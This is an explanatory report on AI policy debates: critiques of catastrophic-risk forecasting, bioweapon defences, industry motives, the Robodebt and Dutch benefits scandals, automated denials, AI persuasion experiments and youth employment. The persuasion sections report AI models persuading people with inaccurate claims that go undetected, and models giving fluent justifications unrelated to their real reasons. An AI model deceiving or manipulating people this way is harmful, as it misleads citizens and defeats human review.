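In AlgorithmWatch's position paper, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp object to a style of reasoning common among longtermists. Suppose someone puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 1%, and counts everyone who might ever be born among the victims. Multiplying 1% by trillions of lives gives a number so large that it outweighs any present harm. But the 1% is only an expert's judgement about something that has never happened, and nobody can check it the way they could check the probability of heads, by tossing a coin many times.

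The critics suspect that these calculations also favour dangers with short, simple chains of causes. Violations of human rights might weaken democracy, and weak democracies might then fail to cooperate against a global threat, but this chain is hard to model and so gets less attention. The critics admit that further research is needed to show how common this bias is.

The critics also dispute the claim that preventing catastrophe is politically neutral. Almost everyone wants to avoid extinction, so a programme devoted to preventing it appears to take no side. In the critics' view, this apparent neutrality lets companies and governments avoid questions that people disagree about, including how to share power over AI. The same criticism applies to the argument that weapons should come first because nobody defends bioterrorism.

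Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, also reject such probabilities in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. Forecasters of AI catastrophes have neither comparable past cases nor a precise model, so their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

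These objections weaken forecasts of extinction more than the case about weapons, which doesn't depend on trillions of future people. If an engineered pandemic would kill 10 million people and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year. Researchers can also measure part of the risk, as Active Site did with its novices. But if the true chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected toll is only 100 a year. An error of that size is quite possible, since Olvera's two specialists disagreed widely about how many people already have the skills.

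Defenders of estimates can fairly reply that people who refuse to give a number are still guessing. An official who spends the whole budget on preventing faulty benefit decisions is acting as if an attack were very unlikely. Loi and colleagues are open to some forecasting, as long as it doesn't override questions of justice and autonomy. Companies also rely on such calculations less than the criticism might suggest. OpenAI's five criteria, for example, include whether a harm is plausible and whether it is severe, but don't involve multiplying one by the other.

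### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor write that the risk of bioweapons "is real", but they consider it no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since information about such weapons is already online. They disagree with the companies mainly about where to put the defences.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model asked for a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or fraud, because that depends on what the person does with it afterwards. Refusing every such request would make the model useless, while accepting them all would help criminals. They therefore want the main defences at the points where an attacker has to act. These include email filters and secure browsers for fraud and, for biological weapons, checks on people who order DNA, equipment and other materials.

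The critics also oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that keep powerful AI in few hands. If most businesses relied on the same few models, a flaw in one model could affect all those businesses at once. Such policies would also give the remaining AI companies more power.

"AI as Normal Technology," by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, contains the clearest statement of the critics' ranking. If AI is a normal technology, they write, then discrimination, job losses, concentrated power and the decline of the free press become "far more important" than catastrophic risks. A normal technology, in their sense, is one that people continue to control and that changes the economy over decades, as electricity did. They accept that policies suited to this future could be dangerous if AI became superintelligent.

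Narayanan and Kapoor's point about context is stronger for emails than for pathogens. Very few people have an innocent reason to ask how to reconstruct a pandemic virus, and a company can verify who they are. Defences outside the model also have large gaps, as the MIT study of DNA suppliers showed. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a model's refusals can slow down casual attackers, and the access argument is largely about such novices. It is therefore reasonable to use both types of defence. Their objection is strongest against companies and governments that spend heavily on filtering chatbots while leaving DNA orders largely unchecked.

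### Who gains from the warnings?

Many critics suspect that AI companies talk about catastrophes because it is good for business. Some argue that such warnings do the companies little harm. Loi and colleagues observe that if superintelligence stays under control, the companies keep their profits, and if it doesn't, profits no longer matter. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute points out that OpenAI calls for regulation of artificial general intelligence, or of models above some threshold, that would leave out everything it already sells.

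Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares the AI industry with the tobacco industry. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies instead fill the debate with possible future risks.

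Another version of this objection is that the warnings make the product look impressive, because a chatbot that could help make a pandemic must be very capable. The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that the companies' alarms are part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power". According to the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington, where she is a faculty associate, she thinks they distract from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers.

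Some critics also suspect that safety rules protect large companies with closed models from competitors that release their weights. The Nation reports that David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Khlaaf is just as suspicious of rules that the industry writes for itself, but she wants independent oversight with meaningful penalties, as in aviation and banking.

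Breakthrough Journal notes that some people take developers' warnings about their own products as proof that the danger must be real, while others take them as proof of a commercial motive. The warnings alone don't settle the matter, and what companies are willing to pay for is better evidence. If the warnings are mainly a strategy, companies would be expected to support rules that burden their rivals or apply only to future products, and to abandon safeguards that become expensive. If the warnings are sincere, companies would be expected to accept costs on products they already sell, even when competitors don't.

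By this test the record is mixed. OpenAI's carefully limited requests support the critics, and so does Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause even if others carried on. But Anthropic pays to run classifiers on models it already sells, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, though not because of biological weapons. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) asks governments to require developers to test their most capable models, bring in outside evaluators and report incidents. These rules would bind Anthropic itself, but they concern catastrophic risks and would not restrict a customer that used its models to replace staff. So the evidence is against the claim that the warnings cost the companies nothing, but it remains plausible that they leave the main business model alone.

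People with no AI model to sell also worry about weapons. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 experts met in California in April 2026 to discuss AI and nuclear and biological weapons. Andrew Weber, who oversaw the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes under President Obama, wants only trusted researchers to have access to the most capable biological AI, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026). His proposal would favour companies with closed models, but he could still be right about the danger. The sensible response to a conflict of interest is to have outsiders measure the risk and to check whom a proposed rule would exempt.

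### Who chose the ranking?

Khlaaf and West base their argument about legitimacy on the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who developed some of the first methods of risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy technologists should measure a risk, while the public and its representatives decide how much to accept, because comparing harms involves values as well as facts. For example, disabling one person for a year causes the same total days of disability as disabling 365 people for a day each, but Starr noted that a society concerned with individuals would consider the first case worse.

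An AI company takes over the role that Starr left to the public when it writes its own threshold, tests its own model and decides whether to release it. In September 2026, according to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf called this kind of self-reporting a conflict of interest and a "subversion of democratic processes".

People who are very worried about weapons can make the same objection. Representative Greg Casar complained that Americans are "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction", as Common Dreams reports. He wants Congress to ban the use of AI to create biological or nuclear weapons.

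Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned about legitimacy for a different reason. They think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject, such as the belief that superintelligence is coming. They could therefore still object to thresholds that an elected body set after a proper public debate, even though that process might satisfy Khlaaf and West.

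Defenders of the current priorities can point out that elected legislatures in California and New York chose definitions of catastrophic risk that resemble the companies' own. The European example helps them less, because some of the lawmakers behind the AI Act objected to the draft code. Companies also have to decide about new models before any public assembly could meet. And a fairer process might produce the same ranking, because everyone is exposed to a pandemic and most people might want protection from it first. The objection is therefore a good argument for changing who decides, but it doesn't establish which risks should come first. Public surveys, covered later, give some indication of what people would choose.

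### Which objections would survive proof of the danger?

The critics differ more about weapons than their shared opposition to the current priorities might suggest.

| Critics | View of the weapons risk | What they want most |
|---|---|---|
| Khlaaf and colleagues | "Hypothetical"; the focus on it hides military harms | Separation of military AI from commercial models and personal data |
| Hazra and colleagues | Pressing, but only part of what safety should cover | Protection for workers and creators |
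| Loi and colleagues | Their target is superintelligence, not weapons | Attention to rights, and a say for the people affected |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Real, but not specific to AI | Defences outside the model, and less concentration of power |

If a new laboratory trial found that a current model tripled the number of novices who could complete the core steps of making a virus, Khlaaf and colleagues could no longer call the risk hypothetical. Bender's charge that claims are unsubstantiated would fail for this ability, though not necessarily for others. The objection about false precision would weaken because researchers would have measured one important part of the risk, but they still wouldn't know how many people would attempt an attack.

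If a model really could help a novice make a virus, the objections about loose standards and legitimacy would become more urgent. There would be a stronger case for precise thresholds, outside inspectors and binding law instead of relying on a company's own judgement. The objection about military AI would be unaffected, since air strikes would be just as deadly.

Narayanan and Kapoor could use the same result to demand stricter checks on DNA orders, but they would also have to give more weight to filters on the models themselves. The case for protecting workers would be as strong as before, but it would be harder to argue that this should come first. Hazra and colleagues would find their call for open weights the hardest to defend, because anyone who downloaded such a model could remove the filters and get the same help as the novices in the trial.

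## What harm have automated decisions done, and how does AI affect democracy?

Critics can point to harm from automated decisions that courts and parliaments have already documented. The Australian government demanded money it had no legal right to from about 433,000 people, and the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Both used automated systems, though these were very different from modern chatbots. There is less evidence about AI's effect on democracy. Researchers have shown in experiments that AI can out-argue experts, but the experiments can't show whether it has changed an election result.

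### Robodebt

Australians on social security have to report what they earn, and higher earnings usually mean a smaller payment. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services used an automated process, now known as Robodebt, to find people who might have reported too little. Beach (2026), the judge who approved the final settlement, described the process in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The department took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the fortnightly average with what the person had reported. If the figures didn't match, the person had to explain why. Anyone who didn't supply enough information was treated as owing the government money.

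The scheme's mistake was to average income over the year. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stopped work, claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income. Her A$13,000 for the year averages A$500 a fortnight, so she would seem to have hidden A$500 of income in every fortnight she spent on benefits. An expert report for the royal commission that investigated the scheme, summarised in Austaxpolicy, found that averaging was particularly unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

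The student could show that she didn't owe the debt only by proving what she had earned in each fortnight. Self-Employed Australia quotes the royal commission's criticism of the government for expecting people to have such proof from up to five years earlier, when they had no reason to think they would need it. If she couldn't find the records, the department could deduct the debt from her later benefits, or take it from her tax refund or bank account.

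The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion this way and collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 people. Tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt, and the government had legal advice that the method was unlawful. But each decision settled only one person's case, and the department kept using the method on everyone else.

Beach wrote that many documented deaths were connected to a Robodebt. Mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices gave evidence to the royal commission, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The commission reported in July 2023. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted its finding that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

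Compensation came slowly. The government refunded or cancelled the debts and paid about A$112 million in 2022 under a first settlement, from which about 45% of recipients got less than A$100, according to SBS News. Evidence from the royal commission then helped the claimants reopen the case. In June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million, of which A$35 million goes to the company that financed the lawsuit. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) gives a figure of about 125,000 registered claimants, so the average payment would be around A$3,500 if all of them qualify. It also puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the debts the government had claimed.

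People who choose a fixed sum should receive it by March 2027. Those who want their own losses assessed will wait until at least mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. That is more than eight years after the scheme ended.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents who pay for childcare can claim an allowance from the state. The tax office used a risk classification model, a program that scored applications, to decide which parents a civil servant should check. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all the applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely to face checks or enforcement, NL Times reported.

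A civil servant was supposed to catch the program's mistakes, but in many cases staff did not examine the accusations properly, according to NL Times' *Over 68,000 people come forward as victims of benefits scandal*. The tax office also treated minor errors, such as sending a document late, as signs of fraud. It stopped some parents' allowances without warning them by letter, so they had no chance to show that they had done nothing wrong.

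Many families fell deep into debt. By February 2024 the state had taken over or cancelled €887 million in debts and arrears, most of it connected with the scandal, according to NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024). An official committee found that the tax office's debt recovery often made existing family problems worse. The authorities took some children from their parents in situations that might have been prevented, NL Times reported.

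The broadcaster RTL exposed the scandal in 2018, and the cabinet resigned over it in January 2021. A later parliamentary inquiry concluded that the cabinet and parliament had failed the public, that agencies such as the tax office had acted unlawfully, and that the courts had offered no protection, as NL Times reported in *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024).

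The number of victims is still in dispute. The government offered €30,000 to each household that passed a quick initial check. By the deadline at the end of 2023, 68,376 people had come forward, and by the following month officials had recognised 33,335 of them as victims, according to DutchNews (2024). Eventually 44,000 people received compensation. NL Times reported that a newspaper's unnamed sources said at least 20,000 of them had not been victims, because the tax office had in fact sent them the warning letters. The finance ministry replied that officials had assumed the records of letters were incomplete, so the government had chosen to believe parents who said they had received none, according to NL Times (2026).

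If the sources are right, the figure of 44,000 victims is nearly twice the true one, though more than 20,000 families would still have been harmed. The dispute also shows how hard it is to repair such a harm years later. NL Times put the expected cost of the whole recovery operation at €11.7 billion. In January 2025 a committee warned that full compensation could take 15 to 20 years unless the government intervened (NL Times, *Benefits scandal compensation could take 20 years if gov't doesn't intervene*, 2025).

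### How one error reaches so many people

A caseworker who misunderstands a rule harms the people whose files she handles, but the same mistake in software affects everyone the software checks until somebody with authority over the whole system changes it. In both countries the government also put the burden of proof on people who often lacked the records, time or money to defend themselves.

A right of appeal is supposed to correct such mistakes, but few people use it. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a review by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined 19 companies that run private plans under Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. In June 2024 these companies refused 12% of requests for admission to a nursing facility after a hospital stay. Patients and their doctors appealed against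 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of the decisions appealed.

That makes 120 refusals per 1,000 requests. About 22 led to an appeal, and about 21 of those appeals succeeded. Nobody challenged the other 98. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 95% success rate doesn't mean that 95% of all refusals were mistaken. But if even a quarter of the unchallenged refusals were mistaken, appeals corrected fewer than half of the mistakes.

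The inspector general did not attribute the refusals to an algorithm, but a lawsuit concerns one used by naviHealth, a contractor that handled half of the requests and had an even higher rate of reversals on appeal (97%). The program, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need care by comparing them with a database of six million others. The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle, sued naviHealth's owner, UnitedHealth, in 2023, alleging that it used the program's estimates to cut off payment against doctors' advice. naviHealth denies that the program decides what the insurer covers, according to Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims*.

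The claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" comes from this lawsuit. The plaintiffs based it on the share of challenged refusals that the insurer reversed, so it has the same weakness as the 95% figure. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* reports that a judge let the claims for breach of contract go ahead in February 2025. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over information about how it built the program and whether it meant the program to replace doctors. The court has not yet decided whether other patients can join as a class. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that patients in a separate case, over automated refusals by the insurer Cigna, asked in October 2026 to sue as a class of three million.

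The best-known case about hiring is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, sued the software company Workday in 2023, saying its screening system had rejected him 80 to 100 times. More than 15,000 people have since joined the part of the case about age. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to remove them from the case and to refuse permission for wider class actions on race, sex, age and disability. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

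Workday argues that employers make the decisions, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It also says that applicants reported the same results from 112 employers that had switched on the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) points out that these are the company's arguments, not findings by the court.

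Workday may be right, but rejected applicants can rarely find out whether software scored them, which makes discrimination hard to prove if it happened. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi* reports that experts told Reuters this may explain why there have been so few such lawsuits. People in the benefits scandals at least received a demand for money that a lawyer could examine.

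### Could AI laboratories have prevented this?

Robodebt relied on simple arithmetic. The Dutch model was more sophisticated, but the law and the officials who applied it did much of the damage. The Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht*, the Dutch inquiry's full report, concludes first that bad choices in making and carrying out legislation laid the basis for much of the misery. No capability test at an AI company would have prevented either scandal, and officials who disregarded their own lawyers would probably have disregarded a chatbot's warning too.

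This is a good objection to anyone who cites the scandals as proof that AI companies have neglected their duties. It is weaker against critics who want governments to assess how automated systems affect people's rights, because such an assessment could have exposed the flaw in Robodebt however simple the software was. The danger from weapons may grow as models become more capable, but it isn't obvious that a more capable model would have done the Australian student more harm than Robodebt's simple division did.

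The main reason to expect more harm is that language models can automate more kinds of decision. Robodebt needed numbers in a database, but a language model can read a doctor's letter, a CV or a social worker's notes, so an agency could hand over decisions that used to require a person's judgement. The mistakes may also be harder to find. Anyone with a calculator could check the student's average, but a language model can produce a well-written reason for refusing her that has little to do with what led to the result. And if hundreds of employers rely on the same model, all of them may reject someone it underrates. Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software, although many of them don't use the disputed features.

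AI companies also have a more direct responsibility for language models than they had for Robodebt, because an agency may now buy its decision system from them. A company could, for example, give its model two benefit claims that are identical except for the claimant's name and check whether the answers differ. It could also forbid customers from using the model to refuse benefits without proper review by a person.

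Language models might also help claimants. If most people don't appeal because the paperwork is too difficult, a chatbot that explains the rules and drafts the letter could help them more than a new regulation would. So although the older systems have clearly done harm, it is uncertain whether language models will make automated decisions more harmful on balance.

### Persuasion

People who cannot contest an official decision have lost part of what democracy is supposed to give them. Many critics, and some AI developers, also fear that AI will change what citizens believe and whom they vote for. The best evidence on this is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments that included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers, several of whom work at Britain's AI Security Institute, registered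 the design of all four experiments in advance.

In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with a position on British policy. They then had a text conversation with an AI model or a person who tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. The human experts were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The debaters chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours on average, and could win up to £1,000.

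| Human persuaders | Average shift compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public (132) | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament (87) | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters (56) | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters who returned for coaching (43) | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount. No individual human did better than the AI average.

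The AI's advantage came mainly from how much it could write. It sent replies of about 294 words almost at once, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable factual claims it made in each conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The groups that made more claims changed people's minds more.

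In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. On average, those who had talked to AI gave about 21p more than the control group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7p more. This matters because it is harder to get people to give away even a few pence than to change their answers on a questionnaire.

Five to ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the 2,782 people from the first three experiments who were questioned again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

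### What happens in real campaigns

Nobody in these experiments cast a vote. Participants had agreed to take part in paid research and talked for a median of 14 minutes, longer than most voters would talk to a stranger from a political campaign. A two-point shift in agreement with a policy also does not imply a two-point shift in an election, because people choose a party for many reasons and may not care much about that policy.

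Hackenburg and colleagues cite field research in which text conversations measurably affected voters' behaviour and canvassers changed political attitudes for a long time. But they note that each message in a campaign may have only a modest effect, and that existing opinions and limited attention have historically made it hard to change many people's minds for good. The number of people a campaign reaches often matters more than how persuasive it is.

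AI could get around that limit if people start the conversation themselves. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Small effects could then add up over repeated conversations, which an experiment with a single 14-minute conversation can't measure. Rival campaigns with equally good AI could also cancel each other out. The experiments therefore show that AI can persuade people, but its effect on who wins elections is still a forecast. They also show that researchers can measure how persuasive a model is before a campaign uses it, which weakens OpenAI's case for relying on monitoring after release.

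### Deception

In the experiments, inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with changed minds as accurate ones. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up. Some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, but others were far less accurate.

So the public can't be relied on to filter out falsehoods in a fast conversation, and much depends on the companies that train the models and the campaigns that instruct them. Labelling messages as AI-written may not help much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which telling readers that AI had written a message did not make it less persuasive.

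A dishonest campaign could exploit this measured weakness in how people judge claims, but it is less clear how often campaigns do. Political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with the public, but such reports don't show how many people changed their minds. The experiments also used only text, so they didn't measure how fabricated videos or recordings affect voters.

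The finding may also matter for automated decisions, because many proposals for making these systems safe rely on an official to check the recommendation. If ordinary people struggle to spot false claims in a fluent argument, a caseworker with fifty files to approve might do no better. But nobody in the experiments was a caseworker, and an official who has the file has a better chance of checking the facts, so an agency should test whether human review catches errors before relying on it.

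### Surveillance and concentrated power

Robodebt and the Dutch risk model both relied on data the state already held about its citizens. The Australian government used tax records to pursue people on benefits, and the Dutch tax office disproportionately targeted families of foreign descent. Both are documented abuses of personal data by democracies, and neither government needed advanced AI or set out to suppress its opponents.

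The greater fear is that a government will do such things deliberately and to everyone. Reading millions of people's messages used to require a huge staff, but a language model could sort through them cheaply and pick out the critics. Dario Amodei, who expects AI to make permanent repression possible, worries about this kind of power. Like the fear of an engineered pandemic, this is a forecast, and a serious one. The benefits scandals are poor evidence for it, because they arose from carelessness and harshness towards claimants rather than a plan to hold on to power.

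The Dutch and Australian cases are better evidence of how much a democracy depends on people who can object. A Dutch civil servant named Palmen raised the alarm inside the government and called for compensation in 2017, a year before journalists exposed the scandal. Australian tribunal members kept ruling against averaging, and lawyers and a royal commission eventually made the government pay. If software replaces the officials, fewer people inside an agency will be able to notice an injustice and refuse to take part. Some writers extend this argument to the whole economy and fear that citizens whose labour nobody needs will lose their political influence too.

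According to Hackenburg and colleagues, AI persuasion could concentrate power in two ways. Governments, large companies and rich campaigns may get the most persuasive models first. And even if everyone can use the same models, the companies that make them could decide which positions they can be used to argue for. A party might then find that the most persuasive model can be used to argue for its opponent but not for it. Cheap persuasion could also spread power more widely, since a small charity that can't afford professional canvassers could afford a chatbot. Testing a model alone can't show which of these will happen, because that will depend largely on who has access to the models and on what terms.

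## What is AI doing to jobs and creative work?

By late 2026 economists had found that fewer young people were working in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks, but they disagreed about how much of the decline AI had caused. They had not found job losses on anything like the scale that Amodei predicted in 2025 for entry-level office work. Clients also seem to be commissioning less creative work and paying less for it, though much of the evidence comes from freelance websites and surveys by creators' own organisations.

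### How economists measure exposure

Employers rarely record that they gave a task to a chatbot instead of a trainee, so most researchers start by estimating each occupation's *exposure* to AI. They rate how well a language model could do each of the occupation's tasks, then combine the ratings into a score. Software developers and technical writers score high, while electricians and janitors score low. Researchers then check whether employment has grown more slowly in high-scoring occupations.

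A high score doesn't mean that AI is replacing anyone. An accountant who works faster with AI might take on more clients, or her firm might decide it needs fewer accountants. Some researchers therefore use records of what people actually do with AI. Anthropic publishes an index of the tasks people bring to its model Claude. The index separates conversations in which Claude does the work from those in which it helps a person do it. But it covers only one company's users, and Claude itself sorts the conversations.

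The occupations exposed to AI are also mostly office jobs. Many require a degree, and people can often do them from home. Anything else that has hurt office work since 2022 could therefore look like an effect of AI.

### The 19% gap

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the most influential American study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI and divided them into five groups.

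Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the other three groups it grew by about 10%. If each category had started with 100 young workers, exposed jobs would now have 89 and the rest 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110. About half of that gap is growth that the exposed jobs missed, so the 19% figure doesn't mean that a fifth of their young workers were dismissed.

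The researchers found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no widespread job losses. The gap among young workers arose because firms hired fewer of them. Young people in exposed jobs were no more likely than before to leave or be dismissed. Base pay hardly changed, although the records exclude bonuses and shares.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- *A slump in the technology industry.* The gap remained when they left out technology firms or computer jobs.
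- *Higher interest rates.* Allowing for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates made almost no difference.
- *The end of the pandemic boom.* Exposed occupations grew unusually fast in 2020 and then fell back. By November 2022 they had returned to about their earlier position relative to other jobs, but the decline continued for more than three years.
- *Education.* Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the estimated gap between the most and least exposed groups, from 18 percentage points to 9.

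The result for education is hard to interpret. If graduates had a separate problem, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic, the smaller estimate is fairer. But AI may be best at the kind of written knowledge people acquire at university, in which case controlling for education hides part of AI's effect.

The best evidence that AI is involved comes from the Claude index. Youth employment fell in occupations where people mostly have Claude do the work, but not in those where they mostly use it as an assistant. Neither interest rates nor the pandemic would obviously produce that pattern.

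The gap may be smaller nationally. ADP's clients in the study are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed young workers fell behind the least exposed by 13.2 percentage points in the ADP records but by 2.2 points in a large national survey, and the survey figure is compatible with no gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results early indicators and say they have not shown that AI caused the decline.

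### Is remote work the real cause?

Remote work could also explain why firms hire fewer beginners, because people working at home are harder to supervise and teach. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tested this with 243 million records of new hires, taken from résumés, and 407 million job advertisements. The data cover the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025.

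The occupations that AI can help with are largely the ones people can do from home. Rankings of occupations on these two measures have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. When Lambert and Schindler considered AI or remote work alone, each seemed to explain a fall of about five percentage points in the share of new hires going to juniors. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

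The timing also suggests that AI is not the only cause. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the share of new hires going to juniors began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. A working paper by the economist Joshua Mask also found no consistent negative effect in occupations exposed to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026).

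Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could with ADP's payroll records, and exposure to AI still predicted a decline in junior hiring. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. They conclude that the two studies' results differ mainly because of their data. The payroll records are more reliable than résumés and extend to mid-2026, but they cover only one company's clients in one country.

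Remote work and AI probably both contributed to the decline. Remote work can explain why it began before ChatGPT, but does not explain as well why the gap was still widening in 2026. The two causes may also be connected, as Forked Lightning suggests that remote work broke junior jobs into separate written tasks, which made them easier to hand to AI.

The right response depends on the cause. Lambert and Schindler find their result encouraging because managers can learn to train remote workers. They say more dramatic policies would be necessary if AI were the main cause. They don't rule out large effects from AI after 2025.

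### Why graduate unemployment has not jumped

In 2026 Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, worried that new graduates might face their highest unemployment in years. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked this with the monthly survey the American government uses to measure unemployment. They compared June, July and August 2026 with the same months in earlier years because graduate unemployment always rises in summer.

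The study found that unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Including those who wanted a job but had not been looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

Recent graduates are struggling to find work. Their unemployment rate was 5.7% in June 2026, compared with 4.1% for all workers, according to Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures cited in KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a* (2026). But Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* shows that recent graduates' advantage in finding work had been shrinking since the 2010s. Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* adds that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who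 are less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI.

Fairlie and Wu's result is compatible with the 19% gap. In the ADP records, total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only 1.9%, because other jobs made up for most of the decline in jobs exposed to AI. A graduate who hoped to be a programmer but now works in a warehouse counts as employed, though she may have missed the chance to start the career she wanted. The national survey also covers far fewer young people than the payroll records, so it could miss a modest effect.

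### Results from other countries

Some European figures resemble the American ones. In Germany, the number of people aged 20 to 24 working full-time in highly exposed occupations fell by 14% after the third quarter of 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000, while total employment in those occupations grew by 1.8%. The ifo Institute, which published the figures in November 2026, said that demographic change and longer training could also be causes, according to Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026). In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, although firms that used AI intensively had not reduced their total staff compared with other firms.

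In Canada, however, the monthly hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% between 2022 and 2026 in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs that AI might replace. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* quotes a Statistics Canada researcher who said that tariffs, immigration and population growth make it hard to isolate AI's effect.

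Eurofound, an agency of the European Union, also found no disproportionate harm to young people across the 27 member countries. The share of newly hired young people entering occupations that use AI heavily rose from 27.7% in 2019 to 30.3% in 2025, Infobae reports. Eurofound classified occupations by how much workers actually use AI, while ifo classified them by potential exposure to AI, so the two studies may partly cover different jobs.

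### What national totals can hide

In the ADP records, total employment rose by about 6% while the number of young people in exposed jobs fell. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them were in exposed occupations at the start. An 11% fall in employment in that exposed group therefore removes at most about 0.6% of all jobs in the sample, which ordinary growth elsewhere easily outweighs.

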